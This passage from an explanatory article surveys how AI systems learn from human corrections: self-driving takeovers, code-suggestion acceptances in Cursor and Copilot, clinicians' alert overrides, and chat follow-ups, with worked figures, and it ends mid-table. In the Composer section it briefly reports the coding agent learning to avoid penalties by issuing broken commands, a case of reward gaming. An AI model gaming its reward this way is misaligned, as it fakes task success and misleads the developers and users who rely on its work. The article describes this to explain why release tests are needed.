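- The first part is small when the scorer strongly favours the candidate closest to the path that the car actually took. It applies to every frame, but frames in the six seconds before a takeover count only a tenth as much. The recorded path itself is not among the choices, since picking it would be too easy.
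- The second part applies only to those six seconds. It is large when the recorded path scores higher than a kind of average of the alternatives.

The second part lowers the rating of the path that led to the takeover without treating any particular alternative as right. This makes sense because the car never drove the alternatives, so nobody knows how they would have turned out.

Finally, the best candidate replaces the recorded path as the training target, but only in the six seconds before a takeover and only if it scores more than 0.1 higher. In a sample of the training data, this happened for 34.39% of the frames in those six seconds. Ren and colleagues then retrain the parts of the driving model that propose and choose paths. The scorer does not have to run in the car.

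For the late braking, the method can supply the missing example of braking on time. For the abandoned lane change, it can restore the model's own plan, but only up to the moment of the takeover. After that, the driver's path remains the target, so the model still copies some of the needless correction. The method does not help with the cyclist, because the vehicles save a recording only when somebody takes over.

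### Results in reconstructed scenes

Ren and colleagues tested the retrained model in 596 scenes from takeover recordings kept out of training. They rebuilt the scenes with 4D Gaussian splatting, which turns recorded images into a moving three-dimensional scene. As the model drove, the simulator produced camera images and laser measurements for the car's new position. To succeed, the model had to pass automated checks, such as producing valid paths and not hitting other road users, obstacles or curbs.

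All the methods in the table started from the same deployed model and trained on the same data. The number of scenes of each type can be calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of scene | Scenes | Deployed model | Direct imitation | Ren and colleagues' method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 86.94% | 84.90% | 92.65% |
| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 61.40% | 78.95% | 82.46% |
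| Passing an obstacle despite oncoming traffic | 49 | 40.82% | 38.78% | 51.02% |
| Junction | 189 | 67.72% | 74.07% | 77.25% |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 47 | 42.55% | 63.83% | 72.34% |
| All valid scenes | 587 | 70.87% | 75.30% | 81.60% |

Imitating the drivers directly helped overall, so even flawed takeovers contain useful information. Direct imitation succeeded in 26 more scenes than the deployed model, and the full method succeeded in another 37. Direct imitation did worse than the deployed model on two of the five types of scene, by five scenes out of 245 and one out of 49. These losses fit the idea that late or needless corrections do harm, but they are small enough to be chance, so the overall results are firmer evidence.

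The full method had a success rate of 81.39%, compared with only 76.31% on the same scenes when the scorer learned to prefer the recorded takeover path to the model's plan. The rate was 79.36% without the limits on replacement, when any higher-scoring candidate could become the target, so many recorded paths were evidently fine as they were.

Success also rose with the number of shifts, from 75.25% with a single shift of half a second to 75.93% with shifts of up to 1.5 seconds, and to 81.48% when shifts of 2 and 2.5 seconds were added. Many corrections may therefore have come about two seconds too late, although Ren and colleagues report only one result for each setting, and other training runs might give somewhat different numbers. When the shifts were used without the random variants of the model's own plans, success fell to 73.23%.

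The other vehicles in the test followed their recorded paths no matter what the car did. They did not slow down if the car ahead of them braked earlier than in the recording, or yield if it pulled out in front of them. This could make the test too hard in some scenes and too easy in others, for instance when a vehicle swerves to avoid a danger that is no longer there.

A car that is too cautious can also get a high success rate on such checks. In a similar test in *World Engine* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which trains driving models on reconstructed dangerous scenes, one kind of training raised the success rate from 73.66% to 87.20% but lowered the score for progress along the route from 46.71 to 32.49. Ren and colleagues don't report progress, and they didn't test their retrained model on a road. All of their driving scenes come from takeovers, so the results don't show how well the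 model handles ordinary traffic.

### Using the second before a takeover

TakeVLA also trains on what happened before the takeover, but it changes the model's words instead of the target path. Gao, Liu and colleagues built it on a vision-language-action model that writes what it will do and why before it plans a path (*Learning from Mistakes*, 2026). No expert was driving in the second before a takeover, so there is no good path to copy. But the trainers know why the takeover happened, and they use the reason to write a warning for the model to learn. For example, they might replace an instruction to slow down behind the car ahead with one to stop now and avoid a crash.

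The model then trains in simple two-second reconstructions of the takeovers. It tries several responses and gets a lower reward the further it strays from the expert's path, with a large penalty if it collides.

Gao, Liu and colleagues tested TakeVLA on 220 routes in the driving simulator CARLA. They measured the share of routes that the car finished in time without a violation. They also measured the time to collision, which is the distance to another road user ahead divided by the speed at which the car is closing in. These are the results after one round of training, with each row adding to the one above:

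| Training | Routes completed | Average time to collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 64.84% | 7.23 seconds |
| Takeovers | 68.52% | 7.56 seconds |
| More urgent wording | 68.04% | 7.53 seconds |
| Warnings for the second before | 68.35% | 7.99 seconds |
| Practice in reconstructions | 68.81% | 8.16 seconds |

Most of the gain in completed routes came from the takeovers themselves, while the early warnings mainly gave the car more room. After three rounds of the full procedure, the car completed 73.73% of the routes. Training worked best when takeover data made up about 20% of the examples. It worked worst when takeover data made up all of them, probably because the model began to lose what it had already learned about normal driving.

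The expert in these tests was a computer program with complete information about the simulated world. It took over according to fixed rules, such as when the car was within a second of a crash or had failed for half a second to slow down behind another vehicle, so the trainers always knew which rule had applied. Human drivers, unlike the program, can get nervous or distracted. Somebody would have to work out the reason for each of their takeovers, and a wrong guess would teach the model a wrong warning. The TakeVLA results are good evidence that the time before a takeover is worth using, but the tests did not include the mistakes that Ren and colleagues were trying to repair.

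*DTCCL* (2025) trains the planner of an automated bus on disengagements, which are returns from automated to manual driving started by either the driver or the system. The method creates variations of each case and trains the planner to distinguish safe from unsafe behaviour. In experiments on urban bus routes, it improved overall planning performance by 48.6% compared with direct retraining. This also suggests that a disengagement is more useful after some processing than as an example to copy.

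### Evidence from the road

Tests on real roads are much rarer. *World Engine* includes one, although its training does not use human corrections. Li and colleagues run a driving model on logged scenes and look for scenes where its planned path would hit something or leave the road. They reconstruct these scenes, vary the behaviour of the other traffic, and use reinforcement learning to improve the model. Since the search doesn't depend on anyone taking over, it can find dangers that a supervising driver would have missed, but it can't find a kind of danger that never appears in the logs.

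They applied this to Huawei's driving system, which runs on more than a million vehicles. In simulation, collisions with vehicles cutting in fell by 45.5%, and collisions with pedestrians and cyclists in rare situations fell by 15.8%. They then drove about 200 km in Shanghai, on motorways, elevated roads and residential streets, partly at night. The retrained model needed no takeovers. The original model needed one, when a car began to merge into the lane and the model tried to accelerate until the other driver gave up.

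Li and colleagues list zero disengagements among the headline results on their project page. But the difference between one takeover and none is weak evidence. If takeovers happen at random, a car that needs one every 200 km on average still has a 37% chance of completing 200 km without any, and a car that needs one every 67 km has about a 5% chance. To rule out with 95% confidence that a car needs help more than once per 10,000 km, testers would have to drive about 30,000 km without a takeover. The incident is more informative than the count because it shows what the original model did wrong.

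Human corrections played a part in the field tests for *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026). The vehicle went through nine rounds of driving and retraining, and an expert took over when necessary. When another vehicle cut in from the side, the expert usually stopped abruptly. The model gradually learned to pass behind the other vehicle without stopping unnecessarily. The demonstration covers only one scenario.

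Repeated rounds like these are unusual in driving research. According to the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), trainers still mostly use feedback as a fixed dataset for a single stage of training. Ren and colleagues also used it this way.

### What a falling takeover rate can mean

A company may want to show that its cars are improving by reporting fewer takeovers per kilometre. The difficulty is that the rate depends on the supervisors as well as the car. It can be written as

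$$R = hq + n$$

where $R$ is the number of takeovers per 1,000 km, $h$ is the number of situations that the car handles badly, $q$ is the share of them in which the supervisor steps in, and $n$ is the number of needless takeovers.

Suppose a car handles 10 situations badly in every 1,000 km. At first, the supervisors are alert and a little nervous. They catch nine of the ten and add three needless takeovers, for a total of 12 takeovers per 1,000 km. A year later they trust the car, catch only five and take over needlessly once. The takeover rate has halved to 6, but the car is no better, and the number of mistakes that nobody catches has risen from one to five. Someone who sees only the log can't distinguish this from a real improvement.

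Supervisors find it hard to stay attentive. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) notes that continuous oversight is demanding for operators and makes large-scale deployment harder. People can also come to rely too much on a system that is usually right. Rewarding a low takeover rate could make this worse by giving supervisors a reason to hold back. Gao and colleagues warn in their survey of robot learning that fewer interventions may save money, but that withholding needed help can undermine safety.

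*System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (Zewe, 2026) describes CW-Net, a technique that explains a car's behaviour in terms people can easily understand. Researchers found that the explanations helped drivers predict what the car would do in surprising situations. Better predictions could reduce both needless takeovers, which would lower the takeover rate, and missed ones, which would raise it.

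The rate also changes with the route. A car that needed 20 takeovers per 1,000 km in the city and 2 on motorways would have an overall rate of 11 if it did half its driving on each. If the company cut city driving to a tenth of the total, the rate would fall to 3.8 with no change to the car. A fair comparison of the old and new models would use the same roads, similar conditions and enough distance to observe more than one or two takeovers.

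The takeover rate also depends on which takeovers are counted. More than a third of those in Ren and colleagues' raw logs mainly involved navigation. A company with a similar mix could reduce its reported rate by more than a third by leaving those out. There is a good argument for doing so, because missing a turn is usually less serious than nearly hitting a pedestrian. But a reader who compared the new rate with last year's, which included them, would mistake the change in counting for an improvement.

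A low number of takeovers by drivers means even less for robotaxis with nobody at the wheel. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles blocked Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways after incidents in which they drove through construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The department considered them an "imminent hazard", according to Kelety (2026) in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. A car with no driver on board can make such a mistake without a takeover, so its developer needs other ways to detect it, such as incident reports or a search of the driving logs.

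## Accepted and rejected recommendations as rewards

A programmer who ignores a suggested line of code gives the model only a rejection to learn from, rather than the several seconds of driving it would get from a driver who takes over from a self-driving car. But acceptances and rejections are very easy to collect, and a popular coding assistant gets so many that developers can use them as rewards.

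### How Cursor Tab learns when to stay silent

The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab. Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, a model predicts the next edit, and the editor may show it as a suggestion. Pressing the Tab key accepts it. The feature handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. (Cursor became Grok Build in November 2026, as Bonifacic reports in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026), but its research came out under the old name.)

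Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes nobody could guess from the code what the programmer wants next. In that case, the editor should show nothing. An older assistant, GitHub Copilot, used a separate small model for this decision. It scored each suggestion on 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot skipped any suggestion that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to avoid suggestions that people are unlikely to accept. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the idea with this reward:

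$$r = \begin{cases} 0.75 & \text{if the programmer accepts the suggestion} \\ -0.25 & \text{if the programmer rejects it} \\ 0 & \text{if the editor shows nothing} \end{cases}$$

If $p$ is the probability that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

Showing it therefore has a positive expected reward only if $p$ is above 25%. At 40% the expected reward is 0.15, and at 10% it is −0.15. A developer who wants a different threshold $c$ can give $1-c$ for an acceptance and $-c$ for a rejection. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the chance to jump to another place in the code and suggest more.

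The threshold doesn't have to be a matter of taste. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, derive one from the programmer's time:

$$p^* = \frac{\text{time to check the suggestion} + \text{time spent waiting for it}}{\text{time to write the code after rejecting} - \text{time to fix it after accepting}}$$

Suppose a suggestion appears instantly and takes 3 seconds to check, writing the code by hand takes 20 seconds, and fixing the suggested code takes 5. The threshold is then 3/(20 − 5), or 20%. In practice, these times are hard to predict. Mozannar and colleagues' best model explained only 13% of the variation in checking time.

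To train Tab, Cursor uses a policy gradient method, which adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ in the direction that raises the average reward $J$:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{s,\; a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) \,\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the code and $a$ is the model's action, which may be to suggest nothing. An accepted suggestion makes similar suggestions more likely in similar code, and a rejected one makes them less likely. The average is over actions of the current model, $\pi_\theta$, so each update makes the data already logged slightly out of date. Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data for the next update.

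The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the one before, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 250. Over the same amount of work, the new one would make 790 and they would accept 253. Programmers would accept about as many suggestions as before, but rejections would fall from 750 to 537. The measured benefit is fewer interruptions. These figures don't measure whether the accepted code got better.

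What counts as a rejection also depends on the developer's definition. *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open version of Cursor's method, built by the team behind RLinf, a software framework for reinforcement learning. The editor reports a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, so it would record one when a programmer stops to answer the phone. The team did not have enough users to train on, so a language model scored the code from 0 to 10 instead. A small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9, but these scores reflect the judging model's preferences rather than programmers'.

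### Composer's five-hour loop

Cursor's coding agent, Composer, reads files, runs commands and edits code on request. There is no single key press that accepts its work, so Cursor has to infer approval from what users do afterward. The loop has five steps:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions.
2. Cursor converts the responses into rewards.
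3. It calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights and updates them.
4. It runs a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that the new version isn't significantly worse at anything.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

The loop takes about five hours. The tests are necessary because a model can learn to raise its reward without being more helpful. Composer, for example, learned to avoid penalties by issuing broken commands.

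Jackson and colleagues report A/B testing of Composer 1.5, in which different users got different versions. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. They don't give the starting rates or margins of error, so it is hard to tell how much these changes matter to an individual user. Cursor has since released Composer 2.5.

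An edit that stays in the code is probably a better sign of quality than the key press that accepted it, since the user has had time to find its faults. It still isn't proof, because code can also stay when nobody looks at it again.

Cursor keeps the data almost entirely on-policy for two reasons. The rewards are noisy, so training already needs large batches to make progress, and old data would make this harder. Old data also makes it easier to overshoot. Suppose users complain that Composer's explanations are too long, and an update shortens them. If the trainers keep using the old log, its complaints will push the model toward even shorter explanations. The log has no complaints about overly short explanations to counter this, because its users never saw any.

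Longer tasks will make such quick updates harder. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for hours before a user responds. These agents would get fewer responses, but each would be about a finished piece of work.

### What Copilot's log leaves out

Mozannar and colleagues studied data from 535 programmers at Microsoft who used Copilot for two weeks. The programmers saw 168,807 suggestions and accepted about a fifth of them.

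The log did not record what a programmer was doing when a suggestion appeared. In a smaller study, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labelled each moment with one of twelve states, such as thinking about the code or looking at documentation. Adding these labels raised a model's accuracy at predicting whether a programmer would accept a suggestion from 62% to 84%. Accepting or rejecting a suggestion therefore often reflects what the programmer was doing at the time rather than a judgment of the code.

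A high acceptance rate can also be misleading. Mozannar and colleagues calculated what would have happened if Copilot had hidden the suggestions that programmers seemed likely to reject. In their test data, programmers accepted 22.5 of every 100 suggestions. Copilot could have hidden 52.9 of the 100, and programmers rejected 91.3% of those. Hiding them leaves 17.9 accepted suggestions out of 47.1, an acceptance rate of 38%. (Mozannar and colleagues give 45.6%, which they expect to be too high.) At 38%, the rate is more than two-thirds higher than before, but programmers lose a fifth of the suggestions they would have accepted. Whether they would save time overall depends on how long they spend checking bad suggestions.

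Rewarding acceptance can favour short suggestions too. The first line of a ten-line function is more likely to be right than all ten lines, so a system can get more acceptances by suggesting one line at a time. To test this, Mozannar and colleagues trained a model to predict acceptance and used it to choose how much of a correct solution to show for each of 164 programming problems. When the prompt already contained a line or more of the solution, the chosen length was in the shortest fifth of the possible lengths for over 60 problems, and was a single token (a word or part of one) for at least 40. The model was trained only on reactions to Copilot's suggestions, so some of this bias may come from Copilot. The risk is a good reason for a reward to account for the size of a suggestion, as Cursor's does.

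### Why people accept bad advice and reject good advice

An answer can be wrong in either direction:

| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Accepted** | The person checked it and agreed, or accepted out of trust and was lucky. | The person was in a hurry or trusted the system too much to check. |
| **Rejected** | The person was tired of alerts, preferred another style, or couldn't act on the advice because of a local constraint, such as a lack of staff. | The person noticed the mistake. |

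Training requires knowing whether a recommendation was good, but the log shows only whether it was accepted. The reward is −0.25 both when a programmer rejects working code because of its variable names and when a programmer rejects code because it would delete a database.

### Learning from edits

An edit narrows down what was wrong with a recommendation. Suppose an assistant drafts an email, and the user changes "Hi Tom" to "Dear Dr. Okafor" and sends the rest as it is. The greeting was wrong, the user supplied a better one, and the other sentences were at least good enough to send. If the user had rejected the draft instead, training would have made every sentence in it less likely.

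Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, describe three ways to train on an edit:

- **As an example.** The model learns to produce the edited text.
- **As a comparison.** The model learns that the edited text is better than the original.
- **As a cost.** The more the user had to change, the worse the original was.

For the comparison, they use direct preference optimization (DPO). If $x$ is the request, $y$ the model's draft and $y'$ the user's version, DPO adjusts the policy $\pi$ to increase

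$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the method holds the new model to the old one. The expression grows when the user's version becomes more likely, relative to the old model, than the draft does.

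According to their theory, copying edits works well if people turn a draft into something close to ideal in one go. If people fix only the worst problem and move on, the edited text is still a poor example to copy, but it is better than the draft, so a comparison of the two remains valid.

They tested this with a language model as the user. It had a hidden list of preferences for each type of article, such as bullet points and brevity. Thorough users edited for everything on the list, while partial users edited for a random selection. The table shows how much a thorough user had to edit after training, relative to the length of the draft, so lower is better.

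| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Copying | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Comparison | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing a model during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

For summaries, copying helped a great deal when the edits were thorough and hardly at all when they were partial, as the theory predicts. Combining the two methods was much better for summaries, but it did almost nothing for emails with partial edits. The method in the last row keeps the three trained models from the rows above and switches between them during use, increasingly favouring whichever model's output needs the least editing. It was never the best, but it avoided bad results in every case. Misra and colleagues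 did not test training on the cost alone, which was difficult to implement.

Edits seem to be useful for training even when many of them make the text worse. *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback* (Tucker, Brantley and colleagues, 2024) assumes only that an edit usually improves the text. In one experiment with simulated users, GPT-4 compared summaries by the trained model and the original model. It preferred the trained model's summaries 67.4% of the time when every edit was an improvement, and 67.3% of the time when the share of edits that made the text worse climbed above 35% during training. When the simulated user instead picked the better of two drafts by the model, the figure was 56.0%. One likely reason is that an edit can contain something the model would rarely write by itself, whereas both drafts may have the same fault.

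Neither study involved real people, who may repeat the same mistake. If most users of a writing assistant add the same outdated legal notice, more data will only make the model more likely to add it.

### What clinicians mean by an override

Doctors have rejected software's advice for much longer than programmers have. In many hospitals, they override most alerts about drug doses, allergies and interactions. Some of these overrides may be justified, since many alerts about drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm are based on theoretical or very poor data, according to *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* (Schneider, Punjani and colleagues, 2026).

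A trial in 15 primary care clinics shows that the number of overrides reveals little. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied an alert for patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. When the doctor opened the patient's chart, the alert recommended starting a drug or raising the dose. The doctor had to accept the recommendation, put it off until the next visit, or override it and choose a reason.

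The alert appeared 1,243 times, and doctors overrode it 742 times. In 650 of the overrides (88%), they explained that they would measure the blood pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient. These doctors had postponed the decision rather than rejected the advice. Some also typed comments, such as "angioedema to ACE!", meaning that the recommended type of drug had caused a dangerous swelling, "home BP excellent" and "already discussed". If only the override were recorded, all three cases would get the same label, although the first shows a serious fault in the advice and the third shows none.

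The overrides also understate the advice's effect. Doctors who saw the alerts placed the recommended order in 49.9% of cases, compared with 34.6% for doctors who did not. Samal and colleagues suggest that some doctors closed the alert and then placed the order elsewhere in the system. Training on the overrides alone would penalise advice that doctors later followed.

The patient's history can explain many overrides. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they break down these drugs. Clinicians overrode 60% of the alerts for patients with an earlier prescription for such a painkiller, and only 4% of the others. Rheumatologists overrode 57% of the alerts and emergency clinicians 4%. This difference may arise because rheumatologists see more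 patients who already take these drugs, not because they are careless or especially expert.

The design of an alert also affects whether people follow it. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a study at a specialty hospital, mandatory alerts stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54.2% and reminders 1.0%. The hospital used stronger alerts for some kinds of problem than for others, so the strength of the alert doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, a model trained on these responses could learn that the advice in reminders is almost always wrong, when people had ignored it because it was easy to ignore.

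Some alerts reach the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert meant for staff admitting a patient to hospital that also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that needless alerts can make clinicians override alerts out of habit and miss the ones that matter. Researchers have no consistent way to measure this alert fatigue, according to O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, so it is hard to tell how many overrides it causes.

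Expert review can separate appropriate overrides from inappropriate ones, and the difference matters to patients. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* summarises a study by Wong and colleagues that found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Finding this difference required a reviewer to judge the overrides.

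### When experts accept bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough. Measuring this bias requires cases where the advice is known to be wrong and, ideally, a record of what the expert would have done without the advice. Ordinary logs contain neither, so the evidence from everyday alerts is indirect.

*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reviewed the charts behind 382 medication alerts, of which physicians had overridden 200. Only 28 of the 382 were clinically relevant. Even if all 28 were among the 182 alerts that physicians did not override, the other 154 (85%) were irrelevant, so a trainer who counted all 182 as good advice would be wrong about most of them. The share of irrelevant alerts would probably be lower for alerts in general, because the researchers picked types that physicians often override. Following an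 irrelevant alert may also be harmless.

Samal and colleagues found clearer mistakes with an alert that came with the drug order already ticked. In four cases, a doctor seems to have signed the order by accident. One patient wrote to ask why the visit summary listed losartan, a blood pressure drug the patient had never taken. The doctor replied that there may have been a misunderstanding and cancelled the order. The log recorded it as an accepted recommendation. Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, and they include only errors that somebody noticed.

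### How far to trust the label

The reliability of a yes or no depends on how good the advice was to begin with. Let $g$ be the share of recommendations that are right, $a$ the probability that people accept a right one, and $b$ the probability that they accept a wrong one. The share of rejected recommendations that were right is then

$$\frac{g(1-a)}{g(1-a) + (1-g)(1-b)}$$

Suppose people accept 60% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice. They are equally discerning in both rows of this table:

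| System | Right overall | Right among accepted | Right among rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good adviser | 90% | 96% | 82% |
| Poor alert system | 10% | 25% | 5% |

With the good adviser, acceptances are reliable labels, but a trainer who treats every rejection as a sign of bad advice will be wrong about four times in five. Rejections are reliable with the poor alert system, but three-quarters of the acceptances are mistakes. The trial in Kenya resembles the first row, since clinical officers rejected 232 pieces of advice, of which at least 150 (65%) were good. The irrelevant medication alerts resemble the second. As a model improves, rejections of its advice become weaker evidence of error, even if its users don't change.

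If people accept right and wrong advice equally often, their decisions contain no information about its quality. A trainer can only check this by having experts review samples of both accepted and rejected advice. The result may not carry over from emergency clinicians to rheumatologists, or from warnings to reminders. Reviewers also have to judge rejected advice without seeing what would have happened if someone had followed it.

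A yes or no is a much more reliable answer to the narrower question of whether this person wanted this suggestion at this moment. For Tab, that is mostly enough, because its task is to decide when to interrupt. But a rejected drug recommendation is better treated as a reason to look at the case than as a reward of −0.25.

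## Learning from users' reactions in conversation

In a chat, users often have nothing to accept or reject, and developers seldom learn the outcome. Someone who asks for a recipe, for example, doesn't usually come back to say how the dish turned out. Developers instead look at what users do next, which may be to rate the answer, copy it, complain, repeat the request, say thanks or leave.

### What people do after an answer

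Ratings are fairly easy to interpret, but very few people give them. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, looked for signs of dissatisfaction in 40,000 sessions with a popular Chinese assistant:

| Reaction | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Repeating the request | 10,337 |
| Rephrasing the request | 4,773 |
| Skimming the answer | 756 |
| Complaining | 199 |
| Dismissing the answer | 187 |
| Clicking "dislike" | 65 |

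Dislikes made up fewer than 1 in 200 of these reactions. The rest are more common but harder to interpret. For example, a user counts as having skimmed an answer if they send their next message within 30 seconds and in less than 0.15 seconds per character of the answer. The answer may have been useless, or its first line may have been enough, so a language model checked the cases that such rules picked out.

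Apparent approval can also mislead, since somebody who shares an answer may like it or want to complain about it. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small model that learns from its users, treats thanks for the assistant's effort, sarcasm and settling for less as unclear. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) derives rewards from professional developers' replies to a coding assistant, and labels ambiguous replies neutral because it is "better to miss than to mislabel".

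Users who say nothing provide even less feedback to learn from. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) tests mouse movements and gaze as a substitute for spoken or written feedback. Reward models that saw only the question and the answers predicted users' preferences with about 55% accuracy. Measures of mouse movement and reading were more useful for predicting preferences than knowing which model had written the answer.

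### Rewriting an answer from the user's follow-up

The most informative reaction is a follow-up that explains what was wrong. After the fifth turn of a conversation, such messages make up 83% of what users write, according to Jin and colleagues. Their method, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), uses them as follows:

1. A language model finds the follow-ups in which a user tries again and gives some feedback, such as "Could you provide more details?"
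2. The model rewrites its earlier answer with the follow-up in view.
3. A reward model scores both versions. The trainers discard the rewrite if it scores lower, and also filter out low-quality examples.
4. Using DPO, the trainers teach the model to prefer the rewrite to the original. The input includes a short description of the user's tastes, which a model writes from earlier conversations.

Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. They tested it on later conversations from 100 users. OpenAI's o3 model guessed whether each user would prefer Llama's answer to ChatGPT's original one. Llama's answer won 32.5% of the comparisons before training and 52.0% afterward. In a smaller test, ten people preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's 72.6% of the time.

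Most of this gain did not depend on what users wrote in their follow-ups. When the model wrote its new answers without seeing the first answer or the complaint, it still reached 46.3%, so the feedback accounts for about 6 of the 19.5 points. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a general test of how well models follow instructions, the two versions scored almost the same, at 35.2% and 34.7%. This makes sense if follow-ups mostly reveal what a particular user wants.

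Without the filter in step 3, the gain on the user-based test fell to 2.5 points, because real conversations contain poor requests, harmful feedback and complaints that contradict what the user asked for earlier. Variety among users also helps, since data from 1,268 users gave better results than the same amount from ten.

In a separate test on reasoning, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. Simulated users pointed out mistakes in 10,000 wrong solutions to maths problems, with comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". These comments drew on human labels of which steps were wrong, so they were much more reliable than comments from a student stuck on the same problem would be.

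### Pairing a disliked answer with a fresh one

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does without the reward model that RLHI uses to remove bad rewrites. It uses the real answer that a user disliked as the worse half of each training pair. The model being trained writes the better half, usually after seeing the complaint and an instruction to improve. *DRIFT* trains the model on these pairs with DPO, and the updated model then writes new answers for the next round.

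The method assumes, without checking, that the new answer is usually better. This is plausible here because the disliked answers came from older versions of ChatGPT. The method also suits the data, since GPT-4 labelled about 12% of 88,920 conversations as showing dissatisfaction and only 5% as showing satisfaction.

Before the main training, the model learned from 491 cases in which a user was unhappy with one answer and happy with the revision. The table shows the results for two sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model. WildBench uses difficult requests from real users. The last column gives the AlpacaEval win rate, corrected for judges' tendency to favour long answers.

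| Model and training | WildBench score | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, original | 48.7 | 37.7% | 39.7% |
| 7B, after the 491 cases | 49.1 | 42.7% | 42.1% |
| 7B, after two rounds of DRIFT | 51.7 | 46.6% | 42.7% |
| 14B, original | 55.1 | 36.7% | 43.6% |
| 14B, after the 491 cases | 54.9 | 40.3% | 45.8% |
| 14B, after two rounds of DRIFT | 58.3 | 45.3% | 44.9% |

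DRIFT raised the WildBench score of both models by about three points. It also produced large gains in win rate before correcting for length. After the correction, the 491 cases explain most of the smaller model's improvement, and the larger model did slightly worse than it had before DRIFT.

Wang, Li and colleagues also tried the reverse, using a method called SPIN that ranks answers users liked above the model's own. The smaller model's WildBench score fell from 48.7 to 37.9 in two rounds. The researchers suggest the fixed set of liked answers became stale. Those answers may also have been worse than what the newer model could already write, in which case training penalized its better answers.

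### Comparing word probabilities with and without the follow-up

RLHI and DRIFT compare whole answers, although a user may object to only a few words. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, find those words by showing the model the user's follow-up and measuring how likely it would then have been to write each part of its answer. They call this self-distillation because they use the model's predictions after seeing the follow-up to train the same model to answer without it.

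Let $x$ be the conversation so far, $y_i$ the $i$-th token of the answer, $y_{<i}$ the tokens before it and $o$ the user's follow-up. The advantage of each token is

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability for that token. Training makes a token more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the model gives "YES" a probability of 0.80 without the objection in its context and 0.88 with it. The advantage of "YES" is then log(0.88/0.80), or about 0.1. If the comma's probability drops from 0.60 to 0.03, its advantage is about −3. Training leaves "YES" almost unchanged and discourages the comma, so the model learns to stop after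 one word.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several models on 14,000 logged conversations, which contained about 50,000 exchanges. They used either conversations that an earlier project had selected for their feedback, about 3% of WildChat, or a random sample. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
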